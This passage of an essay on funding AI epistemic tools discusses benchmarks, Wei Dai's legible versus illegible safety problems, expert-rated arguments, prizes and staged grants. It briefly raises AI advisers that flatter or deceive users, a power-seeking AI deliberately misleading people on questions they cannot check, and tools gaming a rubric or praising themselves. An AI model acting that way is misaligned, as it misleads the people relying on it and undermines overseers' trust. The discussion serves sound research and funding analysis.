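If one of these methods works, companies can train against it, and the target is much less likely to stay neglected. Within months of HealthBench's release in 2025, for example, Gunjal and colleagues had used about 3,500 of its conversations for training and kept 1,000 for testing. Researchers at Microsoft and several universities have since used it to compare training methods. Some of these researchers would have worked on medical answers anyway, so HealthBench's popularity does not prove that it drew new effort into the field. The same uncertainty applies to ForecastBench.

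A funder aims to attract companies when it wants a capability to exist and does not mind who builds it. Suppose a $1 million benchmark for weighing evidence leads companies to spend $20 million they would otherwise spend on something else. Officials would probably get a better tool than the funder could have bought directly. Finnveden favours benchmarks partly for this reason, since a good one can inspire work for years.

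But if the benchmark has the same gaps as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, the $20 million would pay for briefings that are longer, more complete and less accurate. Officials would also rely on the briefings because the companies scored well. Without the benchmark, they might have waited longer for a tool but used it more carefully. A misleading surrogate endpoint can cause similar harm in medicine.

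The risk depends on how closely the score matches what the funder wants. It is fairly low for past-casting, where the score comes from real events, although companies might focus on questions that resolve quickly and have clear answers. It is higher for a rubric, and higher still for expert opinions about a definition, because no outside evidence can correct them.

A funder can check for this problem before publishing a benchmark. It could have researchers train a small model against the benchmark, then ask experts who have not seen the criteria to compare the model's answers from before and after training. As in the transfer experiment, 200 comparisons would cost about $20,000. If the experts prefer the answers from before training, the benchmark needs more work.

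A stronger model could still find flaws that the small one missed, so the benchmark would need repeated checks and new questions. Wang, Wang and Deng's software can generate questions for a new date, but someone has to rewrite a rubric when models learn to exploit it. Companies at the top of the rankings have little reason to pay for this work, so a funder might reserve part of the original $1 million for it.

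## The case for and against funding work that cannot yet be verified

For some targets, a funder would not know how to build even a poor benchmark. It could pay for an AI system that does conceptual research, such as working out which AI systems deserve moral concern, and five years later have no agreed way to tell whether the answers were any good. One reason to fund such work anyway is that it is neglected. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has offered another reason: solving the problems everyone can see may do harm while hidden ones remain.

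### Visible and hidden problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), a problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. A chatbot that helps people build biological weapons is an example. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a powerful AI system, or let others deploy it, while they can see an unsolved safety problem.
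2. They may well deploy it despite unsolved problems that they can't see.
3. Solving a visible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones.
4. Work on hidden problems does not have this drawback.
5. Other things being equal, effort should therefore go to hidden problems, and above all to making them visible.

Dai ranks making a hidden problem visible above trying to solve it, because companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise.

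A hypothetical timetable shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose researchers will solve a visible problem (weapons advice) in 2029 and a hidden one (subtle manipulation of users) in 2031. Cautious leaders deploy as soon as they see no unsolved problem, while hasty leaders deploy in 2028 regardless. The table shows how long the deployed system would have each problem.

| What a grant does | Cautious leaders | Hasty leaders |
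|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Manipulation: 2 years | Weapons advice: 1 year; manipulation: 3 years |
| Solves weapons advice a year sooner | Manipulation: 3 years | Manipulation: 3 years |
| Solves manipulation a year sooner | Manipulation: 1 year | Weapons advice: 1 year; manipulation: 2 years |
| Makes manipulation visible | Neither | Weapons advice: 1 year; manipulation: 3 years |

If leaders are cautious, solving the visible problem sooner does harm and exposing the hidden one does the most good. If they are hasty, solving the visible problem helps, but exposing the hidden one helps only if it attracts researchers who solve it sooner.

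Several people who commented on Dai's post thought real leaders were closer to the hasty kind. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another doubted that Anthropic would delay a model's release if the document describing how it should behave were poor. If so, improving that document would make the model safer without bringing its release forward. Dai replied to a similar objection that his argument still holds for whichever problems do delay deployment, which is true, but there may be few such problems.

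Visibility also comes in degrees. A problem may be obvious to researchers, half understood by managers and unknown to legislators. One commenter argued that trying to solve a half-understood problem is a good way to make it clearer. If researchers repeatedly try and fail to stop people from tricking chatbots into giving forbidden answers, those failures also support a more cautious policy. Dai himself mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve a visible problem first to learn how to solve a hidden one.

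### From safety problems to epistemic tools

Dai's argument is about problems that hold back deployment, and few epistemic weaknesses do. A company is unlikely to withhold a model because it forecasts elections badly, so better forecasts should not speed up its release. The third premise therefore fails for most verifiable epistemic tools, and the argument gives funders no reason to think that funding them does harm.

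Legibility also differs from verifiability. Most leaders can understand the question of whether an AI system is conscious, but nobody can check the answer. A flaw in a statistical method may be hard for leaders to understand but easy for a program to detect. Dai's point about neglect still applies, since he expects many researchers and funders to miss the problems that leaders can't see.

The argument applies more directly to tools that reassure leaders. If officials hesitate to let AI advise them on moral questions because they doubt its judgment, an adviser that merely seems wise will remove that doubt. Dai raised a related worry with a co-author of Forethought's April 2026 essay, that leaders of AI companies might read about partial remedies for poor AI reasoning and push ahead without noticing the remaining risk. The co-author replied that people who read about ways to limit climate change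 don't assume those steps would solve the whole problem. Dai answered that readers already have a rough understanding of the climate problem but not of this one, and asked for a sentence or two about the remaining risk.

That request is reasonable and easy to meet in an essay. But a commercial product is more reassuring than an essay, and its maker has little reason to advertise that it may be wrong in ways nobody can detect. So for epistemic tools, Dai's reasoning supports exposing the weaknesses of AI advisers over building more convincing ones.

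### Why feedback matters

The main objection to funding unverifiable work is that the team doing it can't tell which changes help. A team might try twenty changes to an AI philosopher, of which ten would each improve its reasoning by one point and ten would each make it one point worse. With a perfect check, the team keeps only the good changes and gains 10 points. Without a check, it gains nothing on average. If the check is right 60 per cent of the time, the team keeps about six good changes and four bad ones, a gain of 2 points. If the check rewards fluency and is right only 40 per cent of the time, the reasoning gets 2 points worse while its score on the check rises.

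Checks that reward fluency are a real danger. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), the AI model Qwen 3.6-27B graded critiques of arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. An expert had considered 58 of the AI-written critiques and 42 of the human-written ones almost worthless. Qwen gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 per cent of these AI-written critiques, but to only 10 per cent of the human-written ones. Some of the difference may arise because researchers had used AI judges to help select the AI-written critiques.

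Funders have a similar problem when they choose teams. Suppose one applicant in five can really improve conceptual research, and reviewers approve 70 per cent of those applicants and 50 per cent of the others, who are only persuasive. Only 26 per cent of the approved applicants would be good, little better than the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random. In forecasting, where reviewers can ask for a track record, they might approve 90 per cent of the good applicants and 10 per cent of the others. If one applicant in five were again good, 69 per cent of those approved would be good. One commenter on Dai's post, who had given up a lot of income to work on neglected problems, asked how anyone could tell who in such fields was doing worthwhile work and who was wasting their time.

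Conceptual work still gets some feedback. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) starts from the idea that people find it easier to judge an argument than a conclusion. One of its examples is a supposed proof that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

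One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this critique between 0.95 and 1, and they could agree on it without settling whether some other argument might derive a moral conclusion from facts.

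Expert ratings like these can also improve an AI judge. After training on a few hundred of them, Qwen no longer scored any of the 100 poor critiques at 0.9 or above, and most of its gains remained when the critiques were reworded. That is encouraging for so little data. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated nearly all the critiques, so the judge may have partly learned her taste. The researchers also expect that a model trained to score well with this judge would find ways to exploit it.

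### Will conceptual skill arrive without a grant?

If conceptual reasoning would improve anyway, a grant to improve it speeds progress only slightly. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues found that letting models reason at length hardly helped them judge critiques. Their best guess was that companies train models to reason this way mostly on mathematics and code, and that the skill does not carry over to philosophy. But newer and larger models generally did better than older and smaller ones.

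*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings of arguments with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Models' scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Anthropic's Opus 5 led in August 2026 with 73.6. The estimated ceiling is about 91 rather than 100 because the experts themselves disagree. The researchers loosely expect models to approach the ceiling on the argument ratings within about a year, so a funder who paid only to raise these scores might bring the gains forward by a few months. Models could also reach the ceiling and still reason badly about questions on which the experts share a blind spot.

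*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) objects that improving conceptual reasoning could speed up AI in general. Poor reasoning about questions with no known answer holds back AI development as well as safety research, so better reasoning would probably help both. The essay also predicts that trust will be scarcer than skill, because larger models may become good at conceptual work by default but still flatter or deceive people.

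The essay concedes that philosophy is less useful for AI development than general reasoning is, but questions whether anyone can improve one without the other. Skill at code does not seem to bring good judgment automatically. If skill at philosophy also transfers poorly to code, training on it would do little for AI development, but nobody seems to have tested this. The point about trust is harder to answer, because a more skilful adviser could be more convincing when it is wrong.

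### Powerful tools that point the wrong way

This danger is the epistemic misalignment that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden feared in their essay for Forethought. Without a good check, developers may be unable to build a strong tool at all, which would only slow progress. The danger is that their training method produces a strong tool but optimises it for the wrong thing.

The tool might mislead people without seeking power or intending to deceive them, because it has learned that they reward explanations that make them feel they understand. If an AI system did seek power, it could deliberately mislead people on the questions they can't check.

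Using AI systems to grade other AI systems is also risky because each may pass its errors on to the next. If every generation keeps all the errors it inherits and gets another 2 per cent of the sound judgments wrong, about 18 per cent are wrong after ten generations. The total never exceeds 4 per cent if every generation instead corrects half the errors it inherits and adds 2 percentage points of new ones. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that errors stay limited in this way in philosophy.

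Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026). He gives 60 per cent odds that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One of his proposals is for human philosophers to grade the first AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, then for those systems to grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can usually recognise better philosophy than they can write, though he admits that this advantage might run out at some level. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought's podcast, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

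Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden's other main worry is trust lock-in, the risk that people keep using an early tool that does not deserve their trust. Its maker has a commercial incentive to make it praise itself and disparage its rivals, so users who ask it which adviser to trust would get a biased answer. Someone with an agenda might also present a manipulative tool as neutral.

For most epistemic tools, a funder worries that too few people will use them. With conceptual tools, Forethought also worries that people will adopt them before anyone has a good way to tell whether they help. People easily like a satisfying explanation, and no later outcome shows them if it is wrong.

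Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), points out that people often get philosophical questions wrong, usually without lasting harm. Such mistakes become catastrophic when they put the world permanently on the wrong path. A funder therefore has reason to consider the risk of wrong answers together with the risk of making them permanent. An adviser that gives wrong answers to a few researchers does limited damage, but it could do far more if governments wrote its answers into a constitution.

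### Two advisers disagree about digital minds

Two hypothetical AI advisers disagree about whether digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences, deserve moral concern. The first says no and the second says yes. Experts who don't know which adviser wrote which answer consider the answers equally well argued. Of 1,000 users, 700 prefer the first adviser.

The majority is too large to plausibly be luck, but the vote is still very weak evidence of who is right. The first adviser may have won because it was right or because it wrote more gracefully. Its answer also suits people who use AI systems and don't want to worry about them.

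A funder can't play safe by assuming that digital minds are conscious, or by assuming that they aren't, because being wrong either way could be terrible. Forethought fears that people might hand over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious, or fail to treat conscious ones with the dignity they deserve.

A cheap experiment would show whether users are responding to the first adviser's style or to its conclusion. Each adviser writes the best case it can for each answer, which gives four texts. If users prefer the first adviser's texts whichever answer they defend, they are responding to its style. If they prefer the texts arguing for "no" whoever wrote them, they are responding to the conclusion. The funder would still not know whether the first adviser's answer was correct.

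Grading the reasoning can't break the tie either, because the two arguments are equally good. Tests that separate reasoning from conclusions generally have this limit. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) ask models to reconstruct arguments from an encyclopedia of philosophy rather than scoring their verdicts on moral dilemmas, because a verdict mixes a model's values with its reasoning. This is a fairer test of skill, but two models could both pass it and still disagree about digital minds. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian philosopher might be no better or worse than an ideal utilitarian, so greater competence might never make them agree.

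He also describes a proposal by the researcher Carl Shulman that might break the tie. Developers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with known answers, and trust those on the rest. This resembles Finnveden's plan to learn about arguments from forecasts. If the second adviser's way of reasoning did much better on several hundred scored questions, that would be some reason to take its "yes" more seriously. It would be a weak reason if the advisers disagreed because they had different moral starting points, because forecasting elections well does not show that an adviser's moral starting points are right.

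Agreement could also mislead the funder. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting AI systems where very different methods lead them to the same answer. But if both developers trained their advisers on user preferences, the second adviser would gradually learn to say no, and the two would agree because they had learned to please the same users. Agreement is much better evidence if the developers worked independently and neither rewarded a particular conclusion.

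There may also be no single right answer. Carlsmith doubts that existing moral practices extend in only one correct way to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal about how they extend their values, because the values are theirs. If digital minds are a similar case, an adviser could help users work out what their commitments imply. But a very capable adviser might foresee that one wording of the question would lead users to say yes and another would lead them to say no, so asking them would not be neutral.

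Progress on this question could therefore take more modest forms. The advisers might trace their disagreement to one premise, such as whether consciousness requires a living brain, and supporters of both answers could then say whether that premise divides them. Or one adviser might find an error that the other's supporters acknowledge. A funder could also measure whether users who read both answers become less certain and can state the case for the answer they reject. The funder would want to see both changes, because people might become less certain for bad reasons.

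This case gives Dai's argument some support, because the most useful thing to tell a government may be that the first adviser's popularity doesn't show whether its advice is good. But the case also supports his critics, because a funder who paid to make either adviser more persuasive could see that adviser's ratings rise every month without learning whether the funding had done any good.

### Grants that hold up against both sides

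The case for funding work that makes a problem visible holds up fairly well against the objections, partly because a funder can check some of the results. For example, researchers could interview thirty officials before and after a briefing on AI advisers, asking what might go wrong and what evidence would change their plans. A good briefing should improve their answers. But a briefing can also convince officials of a problem that doesn't exist, so the funder should also ask informed sceptics to review it.

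*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) lists problems that Dai has tried to explain over the years. He admits to some hopelessness about getting all of them across, and suggests that it might do more good to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see. A leader could accept this and still not know what to do differently, or could use it to justify waiting forever. The argument is more useful when it comes with examples, such as the two advisers, and a proposal that makes a decision easier to reverse.

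Collecting expert judgments is cheap compared with building a tool. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique. At ten minutes per rating and $100 an hour, three experts could each rate 1,000 critiques for a total of $50,000. The money would be best spent on experts from opposing schools, with every original rating kept alongside any later revision. Future developers could then see where the experts disagreed and whether discussion changed their minds. They could also compare AI judges with these experts instead of only with other AI judges, though the ratings would not settle the moral question.

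Funding theoretical work on what a good check would look like is harder to defend, since there is no obvious way to check the theory. Forethought asks what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated where nobody knows the truth. Researchers can partly test a proposed check on questions whose answers they know but hide, as they did with judges in debates. A check that picked the right side no more often than chance would not deserve trust on questions about digital minds, while one that was right in 80 of 100 debates would deserve a little, and more if it also worked on subjects its inventors had not considered.

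These objections apply most strongly to a grant to build a stronger conceptual adviser and release it to the public. The adviser's makers can't steer it well, users may adopt it for the wrong reasons, and its mistakes could last. A small research version is easier to justify, especially if the funder commissions two that start from different assumptions and pays outsiders to look for errors in both.

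## How a funder can weigh progress it can measure against impact it cannot

Commissioning two small research advisers limits the harm either can do, but the same money could pay for a forecasting system whose accuracy the funder could check within months. To compare such different grants, a funder has to put its guesses about them on one scale. It can extend the speed-up formula by adding the chance that the project works and the harm if people adopt a tool that misleads them:

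value of a grant = (chance of success × months brought forward × benefit per month) − (chance of an adopted but misleading tool × harm)

Every figure in this table is illustrative. Benefit and harm are in points, an arbitrary unit, and each grant costs $1 million.

| Grant | Chance of success | Months brought forward | Benefit per month | Chance of a misleading tool | Harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
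| Forecasting tool | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | Negligible | – | 4 |
| Judgment tool | 0.1 | 6 | 20 | 0.1 | 50 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Benchmark for judgment | 0.3 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 50 | 18 − 2.5 = 15.5 |

The forecasting tool will probably work, but a company would have released something similar two weeks later. The judgment tool has an 80 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Having it for a month is worth twice as much as having the forecasting tool for a month, because officials have no good substitute for it. The benchmark succeeds if it leads somebody else to build a good judgment tool sooner.

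Verifiability affects both probabilities, because a good check helps developers build a tool that works and helps users avoid one that doesn't. Neglectedness affects how many months sooner the work gets done, since a grant saves little time when others are about to do the same work. The two conflict when a good check also attracts companies, because the project is then more likely to succeed but the grant saves fewer months.

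### How firm the ranking is

The judgment tool's lead over the forecasting tool is fragile. Changing any one of its inputs by the amount shown would bring the two level:

| Judgment tool | Assumed | Level with forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Months brought forward | 6 | 4.5 |
| Benefit per month | 20 | 15 |
| Chance of a misleading tool | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Harm | 50 | 80 |

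Without a way to score a tool, nobody can tell whether its chance of being misleading is 10 per cent or 16 per cent. The forecasting tool would also be worth as much as the other tool if its lead were just under four weeks instead of two. Raising its chance of working would not be enough, because it would be worth only 5 points even if it were certain to work.

The benchmark's lead is firmer. Its chance of success would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 16 per cent before the judgment tool matched it, and to about 11 per cent before the forecasting tool did. The benchmark also stays ahead if the funder is too optimistic and all the benefits in the example are half as large as assumed. It is then worth 6.5 points, compared with 2 for the forecasting tool and 1 for the judgment tool. Coefficient Giving suspects in *Hits-Based Giving* that its own models and intuitions are more often optimistic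 than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants.

The benchmark's weakness is the harm it could do if it is flawed. It could mislead the makers of several tools at once, whereas a flawed judgment tool misleads its own users. If the harm from the benchmark were 220 points instead of 50, its value would fall to 7, the same as the judgment tool's.

### What the formula leaves out

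The biggest omission is learning from results. Imagine that each field has two teams that look equally promising, but only one can achieve anything. In forecasting, $1 million is worth 8 points if it goes to the good team and nothing if it goes to the other, for an average of 4. In judgment, it is worth 14 points or nothing, for an average of 7.

A funder with $1 million a year for forecasting could split the first year's money equally between two teams, then give everything to the one that scored better. After four years it would have 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 points. A funder of judgment tools who never found out which team was better would average 7 points a year and also have 28. The forecasting funder would pull ahead in the fifth year. If a benchmark identified the better team after a year, the judgment funder could reach 7 + 14 + 14 + 14 = 49 points in four years.

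The formula also treats each grant separately, although one grant can change the value of another. A benchmark might double the judgment tool's chance of success to 0.2 and halve the chance of a misleading one to 0.05. The tool would then be worth 24 − 2.5 = 21.5 points instead of 7. But if the benchmark also attracted companies and cut the tool's lead from six months to two, the tool's value would fall to 5.5 points. A funder therefore has good reason to fund the benchmark first and decide about the tool after seeing whether companies respond.

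Finally, a funder can't tell from a ranking whether any of the grants is worth making. If a point is worth $100,000 to the public, the forecasting tool returns $400,000, the judgment tool $700,000 and the benchmark $1.55 million, so only the benchmark would repay its cost.

### Why funders drift towards what they can count

A funder that has done this arithmetic may still end up paying mostly for forecasting, because staff and grantees respond to the results that others can see. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee with several tasks and an employer who can't measure them all. One of its examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that such plans would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

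The same thing could happen to a team with a grant for the officials' tool. The team can spend its time raising the tool's benchmark score, which the funder sees, or improving its judgment, which the funder doesn't see. The team likes the work enough to put in 40 hours a week without a bonus, and will divide those hours however the funder asks. If the value of the work is the hours spent on the score multiplied by the hours spent on judgment, 20 hours on each produces a value of 400.

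Now the funder offers a bonus for a higher score. The team works 50 hours and spends them all on the score, because any hour spent on judgment would reduce its bonus. The value is 50 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract they consider pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the employee doesn't mind an uncertain income.

A small bonus can make sense when the unmeasured task is less essential. If the score is accurate, or the team doesn't mind risk, their formula for the bonus comes to

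best bonus per hour = value of an hour on the measured task − (value of an hour on the unmeasured task × hours of it lost)

If an hour of work on the score is worth $100 and an hour on judgment is worth $160, the right bonus is $20 when each extra hour on the score displaces half an hour on judgment. When it displaces 0.7 hours, the right bonus is −$12, so the funder should not reward the score at all. But if work on the score makes work on judgment easier, the bonus should exceed $100, so paying for scores is much safer where this effect is strong.

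Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, and give the first job stronger incentives. For a funder, this suggests separate staff and budgets for forecasting and judgment, because a programme officer responsible for both would always have better results to show from forecasting. In their model, when work is hard to measure, limiting outside activities works better than paying bonuses. A funder could pay the judgment team fixed salaries and restrict how much outside consulting its members do.

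The model depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work because they like it. That is plausible for researchers who chose a neglected field, but a fixed grant to a team that doesn't care whether its tool is right would achieve little.

Andrew Natsios saw a similar drift as head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), he argues that the aid programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country. He blames "Obsessive Measurement Disorder" among the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that oversee the agency. A charity can count the children it vaccinates, but teaching a health ministry to run its own vaccination programme takes longer and depends on local politicians, and nobody can prove before the aid stops that the programme will last without it.

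Health programmes grew from about 6 per cent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. The rule of law and good governance, which Natsios considers among the most important factors in development, received 8 per cent in 2009, or 4 per cent excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. Ease of measurement is only one possible reason for the shift towards health. Natsios points out that no interest group defends disease, whereas better governance threatens powerful people. Health aid also saves lives, so some of the shift may have been wise. Natsios also observes that institution building was increasingly underfunded even within health. This is stronger evidence that measurability affected funding, because institution building and other health work probably differ less in political appeal.

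In one of his examples, the results were measurable but slow to appear. In late 2001 he asked USAID's health staff when a planned network of clinics in Afghanistan would show measurable results. They told him six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent since the end of Taliban rule. Other changes may have contributed, but a funder that demanded results in the first year would have cancelled the programme without learning anything about it.

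### Betting on unlikely successes

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky argued for resisting this drift through "hits-based giving". This means accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. In his example, a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths is no better than one with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. The hits he cites include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill.

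Karnofsky argues that requiring strong evidence conflicts with looking for neglected work. Strong evidence takes sustained, well-funded effort to produce, so a funder that requires it will mostly support ideas that others have already explored. He still wants funders to understand a field deeply, consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the best, and hesitate when a project looks suited to another funder, who may be about to pay for it or may have rejected it for a good reason.

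The argument is stronger for projects that will probably fail than for projects whose success nobody could detect. Farmers could weigh their harvests, and doctors could count pregnancies among women who took the pill. But if a funder backs ten judgment tools and one is excellent, the funder may not know which one to expand. Also, the worst outcome in Karnofsky's example is that the grant does nothing, whereas a judgment tool could leave its users worse informed.

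Coefficient Giving now adds a partial safeguard to hits-based giving. It doesn't require strong evidence, but it tries to support only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", and it rejects a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. An AI philosopher would have trouble meeting this standard, while a set of arguments with expert ratings could meet it easily, even if it were useless.

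Survivorship bias is an obvious objection, since people remember the donor behind the pill and forget donors whose projects failed. Karnofsky acknowledges this but replies that his examples don't come from a huge pool, because each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in the field beforehand. But even a few donors could have funded many projects that failed. *How many hits does hits based giving get* proposes comparing large foreign aid funders from 1975 to 2000, five that took more risks and five that relied more on proven methods. For each funder, researchers would pick four of its ten largest grants, two that probably had the most impact and two average ones. This would be fairer than collecting famous successes, but it could miss small early grants.

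Coefficient Giving names some of its own disappointments. Its support for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a mosquito population, has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives from malaria. After COVID-19 it supported campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, but governments never authorised most of the proposed spending. The funder could recognise these disappointments because it knew which outcomes it was waiting for.

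A funder can take years to change its mind even when it can count results. Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the United States between 2013 and 2021. It then moved the programme into a separate organisation, explaining that its global health grants were significantly more cost-effective. As with GiveWell's malaria vaccine grants, it was hard to know what would have happened otherwise. A funder of judgment tools would face the same difficulty, and would not even have a count of prisoners to start from. If it kept moving its money to projects with higher estimated value, its estimated impact would rise each year even if it were only becoming more credulous.

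### Paying for results

A funder can reduce some of these risks with a purchase commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a written standard. If nobody succeeds, the funder keeps its money. Development economists call this an advance market commitment. *CGD @ 10*, the Center for Global Development's review of its first decade, includes a chapter on it.

The method suits work that is easy to check but has no paying customers, such as the cholera forecasts. A funder could promise $2,000 per district for each month of forecasts that beat the seasonal average, up to $1 million, which would cover 20 districts for 25 months. A useless forecaster would beat the average in some months by luck, so the funder should compare results over a whole year before paying. The method would fail for a definition of manipulation, because the funder would have to pay for any definition that satisfied the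 wording of the contract.

Prizes need less precise standards, because judges can decide after seeing the entries. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran a competition in 2026 for ways to use AI to investigate difficult questions and build knowledge bases that others can extend. According to FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, it set aside about $200,000, with awards of $5,000 to $50,000, and chose three test cases:

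- **The origin of COVID-19.** Two experts judged a 15-hour debate in 2024 and decided that the virus had spread from animals. Six statistical analyses of the same evidence gave results that spanned 23 orders of magnitude.
- **Black holes.** Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create one that destroyed the Earth. FLF considers the case essentially closed, so the challenge is to show what the reassuring argument depends on.
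- **Eggs.** Whether they are healthy is a vague question, and much of the work lies in deciding what to ask.

Testing a method on both settled and disputed questions is sensible because wrong answers are hard to identify on disputed questions, and officials would have little use for a method that works only on settled ones.

The competition's *Judging Criteria* covers seven qualities, including whether an entry helps a thoughtful person reason better, works on other topics and resists sources that try to mislead it. Under these criteria, judges compare each entry with what a standard AI research tool produces on the same question, which keeps prizes from going to work that companies already supply. Judges also favour a rough prototype with a clear method over a polished prototype with an opaque one, which should reduce the advantage of fluent writing.

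Judges also have to try each tool on a question they are curious about. They probably don't know the answer, so they could miss a persuasive mistake. FLF could add a few obscure questions whose answers the organisers know and the judges don't.

Prize entrants normally do the work before they know whether they will be paid, which discourages people without savings. FLF offered comments on early plans a month before the July deadline, and estimated a 75 per cent chance that a winner of $50,000 would be offered further paid work. A prize like this is partly a way to find people for later grants.

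The *AI Philosophy Competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley with money from Forethought, has a target that is even harder to verify. Entrants could submit up to three essays written mainly by AI, with a report on how they produced each one. The judges are philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Submissions closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January.

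Of the $11,000 in prizes, $5,000 is for creative methods. That may be the most useful part, because other people can reuse a method. But one commenter on the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly fix weaknesses that AI companies will remove anyway. A funder could test this by rerunning the winning methods on models released a year later and checking whether they still improve the essays.

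### Using expert opinion carefully

Judging hard-to-verify work usually depends on expert opinion, and hiding the author's name at least stops experts from rewarding reputation. In an essay contest run by FQxI, which supports research on foundational questions in physics, at least two expert readers scored each eligible essay from 1 to 10, and the organisers planned to reveal entrants' names only with the results.

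Two readers are often too few. If one essay deserves a 7 and another a 6, and readers' scores typically stray about 2 points from what an essay deserves, the better essay gets the higher average about 69 per cent of the time with two readers and about 84 per cent with eight. Adding readers does not correct for a preference they all share.

Reviewers can also help improve the work. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* includes a judge's comment that one essay was poorly integrated and might be better split up, which its author later did. For a conceptual project, such comments may be more useful than the score. The funder can check whether the author addressed them, even when nobody can say whether the conclusion is right.

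### Staged grants and stopping rules

A funder that pays in stages can abandon a bad project before spending all the money. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies, awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year in total. In its call for projects that automate research and forecasting, the institute says it may pay larger grants in instalments that depend on progress. Companies can apply but should be ready to explain why they need a grant, which is a simple test of neglectedness.

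A requirement to show "progress" is too vague to stop a grant that everyone involved wants to continue. For the officials' tool, a better rule would be to release $200,000 first, and the other $800,000 only if outside experts in a blind comparison preferred the tool's briefings to a general-purpose model's in at least 60 of 100 cases. A tool no better than the general-purpose model would pass by luck about 3 per cent of the time, while one that experts preferred 65 per cent of the time would pass about seven times in eight. The funder should also plant factual errors in some briefings to find out whether the experts notice them.

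In the worked comparison, such a rule is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong. If it blocks half of the misleading judgment tools and mistakenly blocks one in ten of the good ones, the value of the grant rises from 7 points to 8.3. The funder also saves the second payment whenever it stops a project.

Too many checks can defeat their purpose. Natsios quotes a USAID officer who asked colleagues in the late 1980s how they had spent their time abroad, and found that routine requirements took up almost all of it. A funder would probably learn more from one well-designed test before a large payment than from monthly reports.

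A very short deadline favours projects that can show results quickly. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, and the Cosmos Institute offered $1 million in cash and computing credits for AI projects on truth-seeking. Most grants were between $1,000 and $10,000, and recipients had 90 days to produce a working prototype. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes two projects whose prototypes would give a funder very different evidence. Hydrangea labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, so a reader can check a label by opening the source. Norma is meant to identify the moral values behind political claims, but it could run perfectly and still identify the wrong ones.

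### Computing power, data and early users

Computing credits help most when a developer already has a reliable way to test its tool. A forecasting team can use them to try hundreds of versions of its system on questions with known answers and keep the best. A team that can only measure user satisfaction could end up using them to make its tool more persuasive, so a funder should wait to give it credits until it has a better measure to optimise for.

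Data and benchmarks suit targets where experts can recognise good work but nobody has collected enough examples. The Foresight Institute's call includes systems for collecting researchers' working notes and software that writes large numbers of self-resolving forecasting questions. Most of the forecasting work in the call is fairly easy to score. The institute's past grants include work on predicting whether scientific findings will replicate, which relies more on judgment, but someone can still check the answer by repeating the study.

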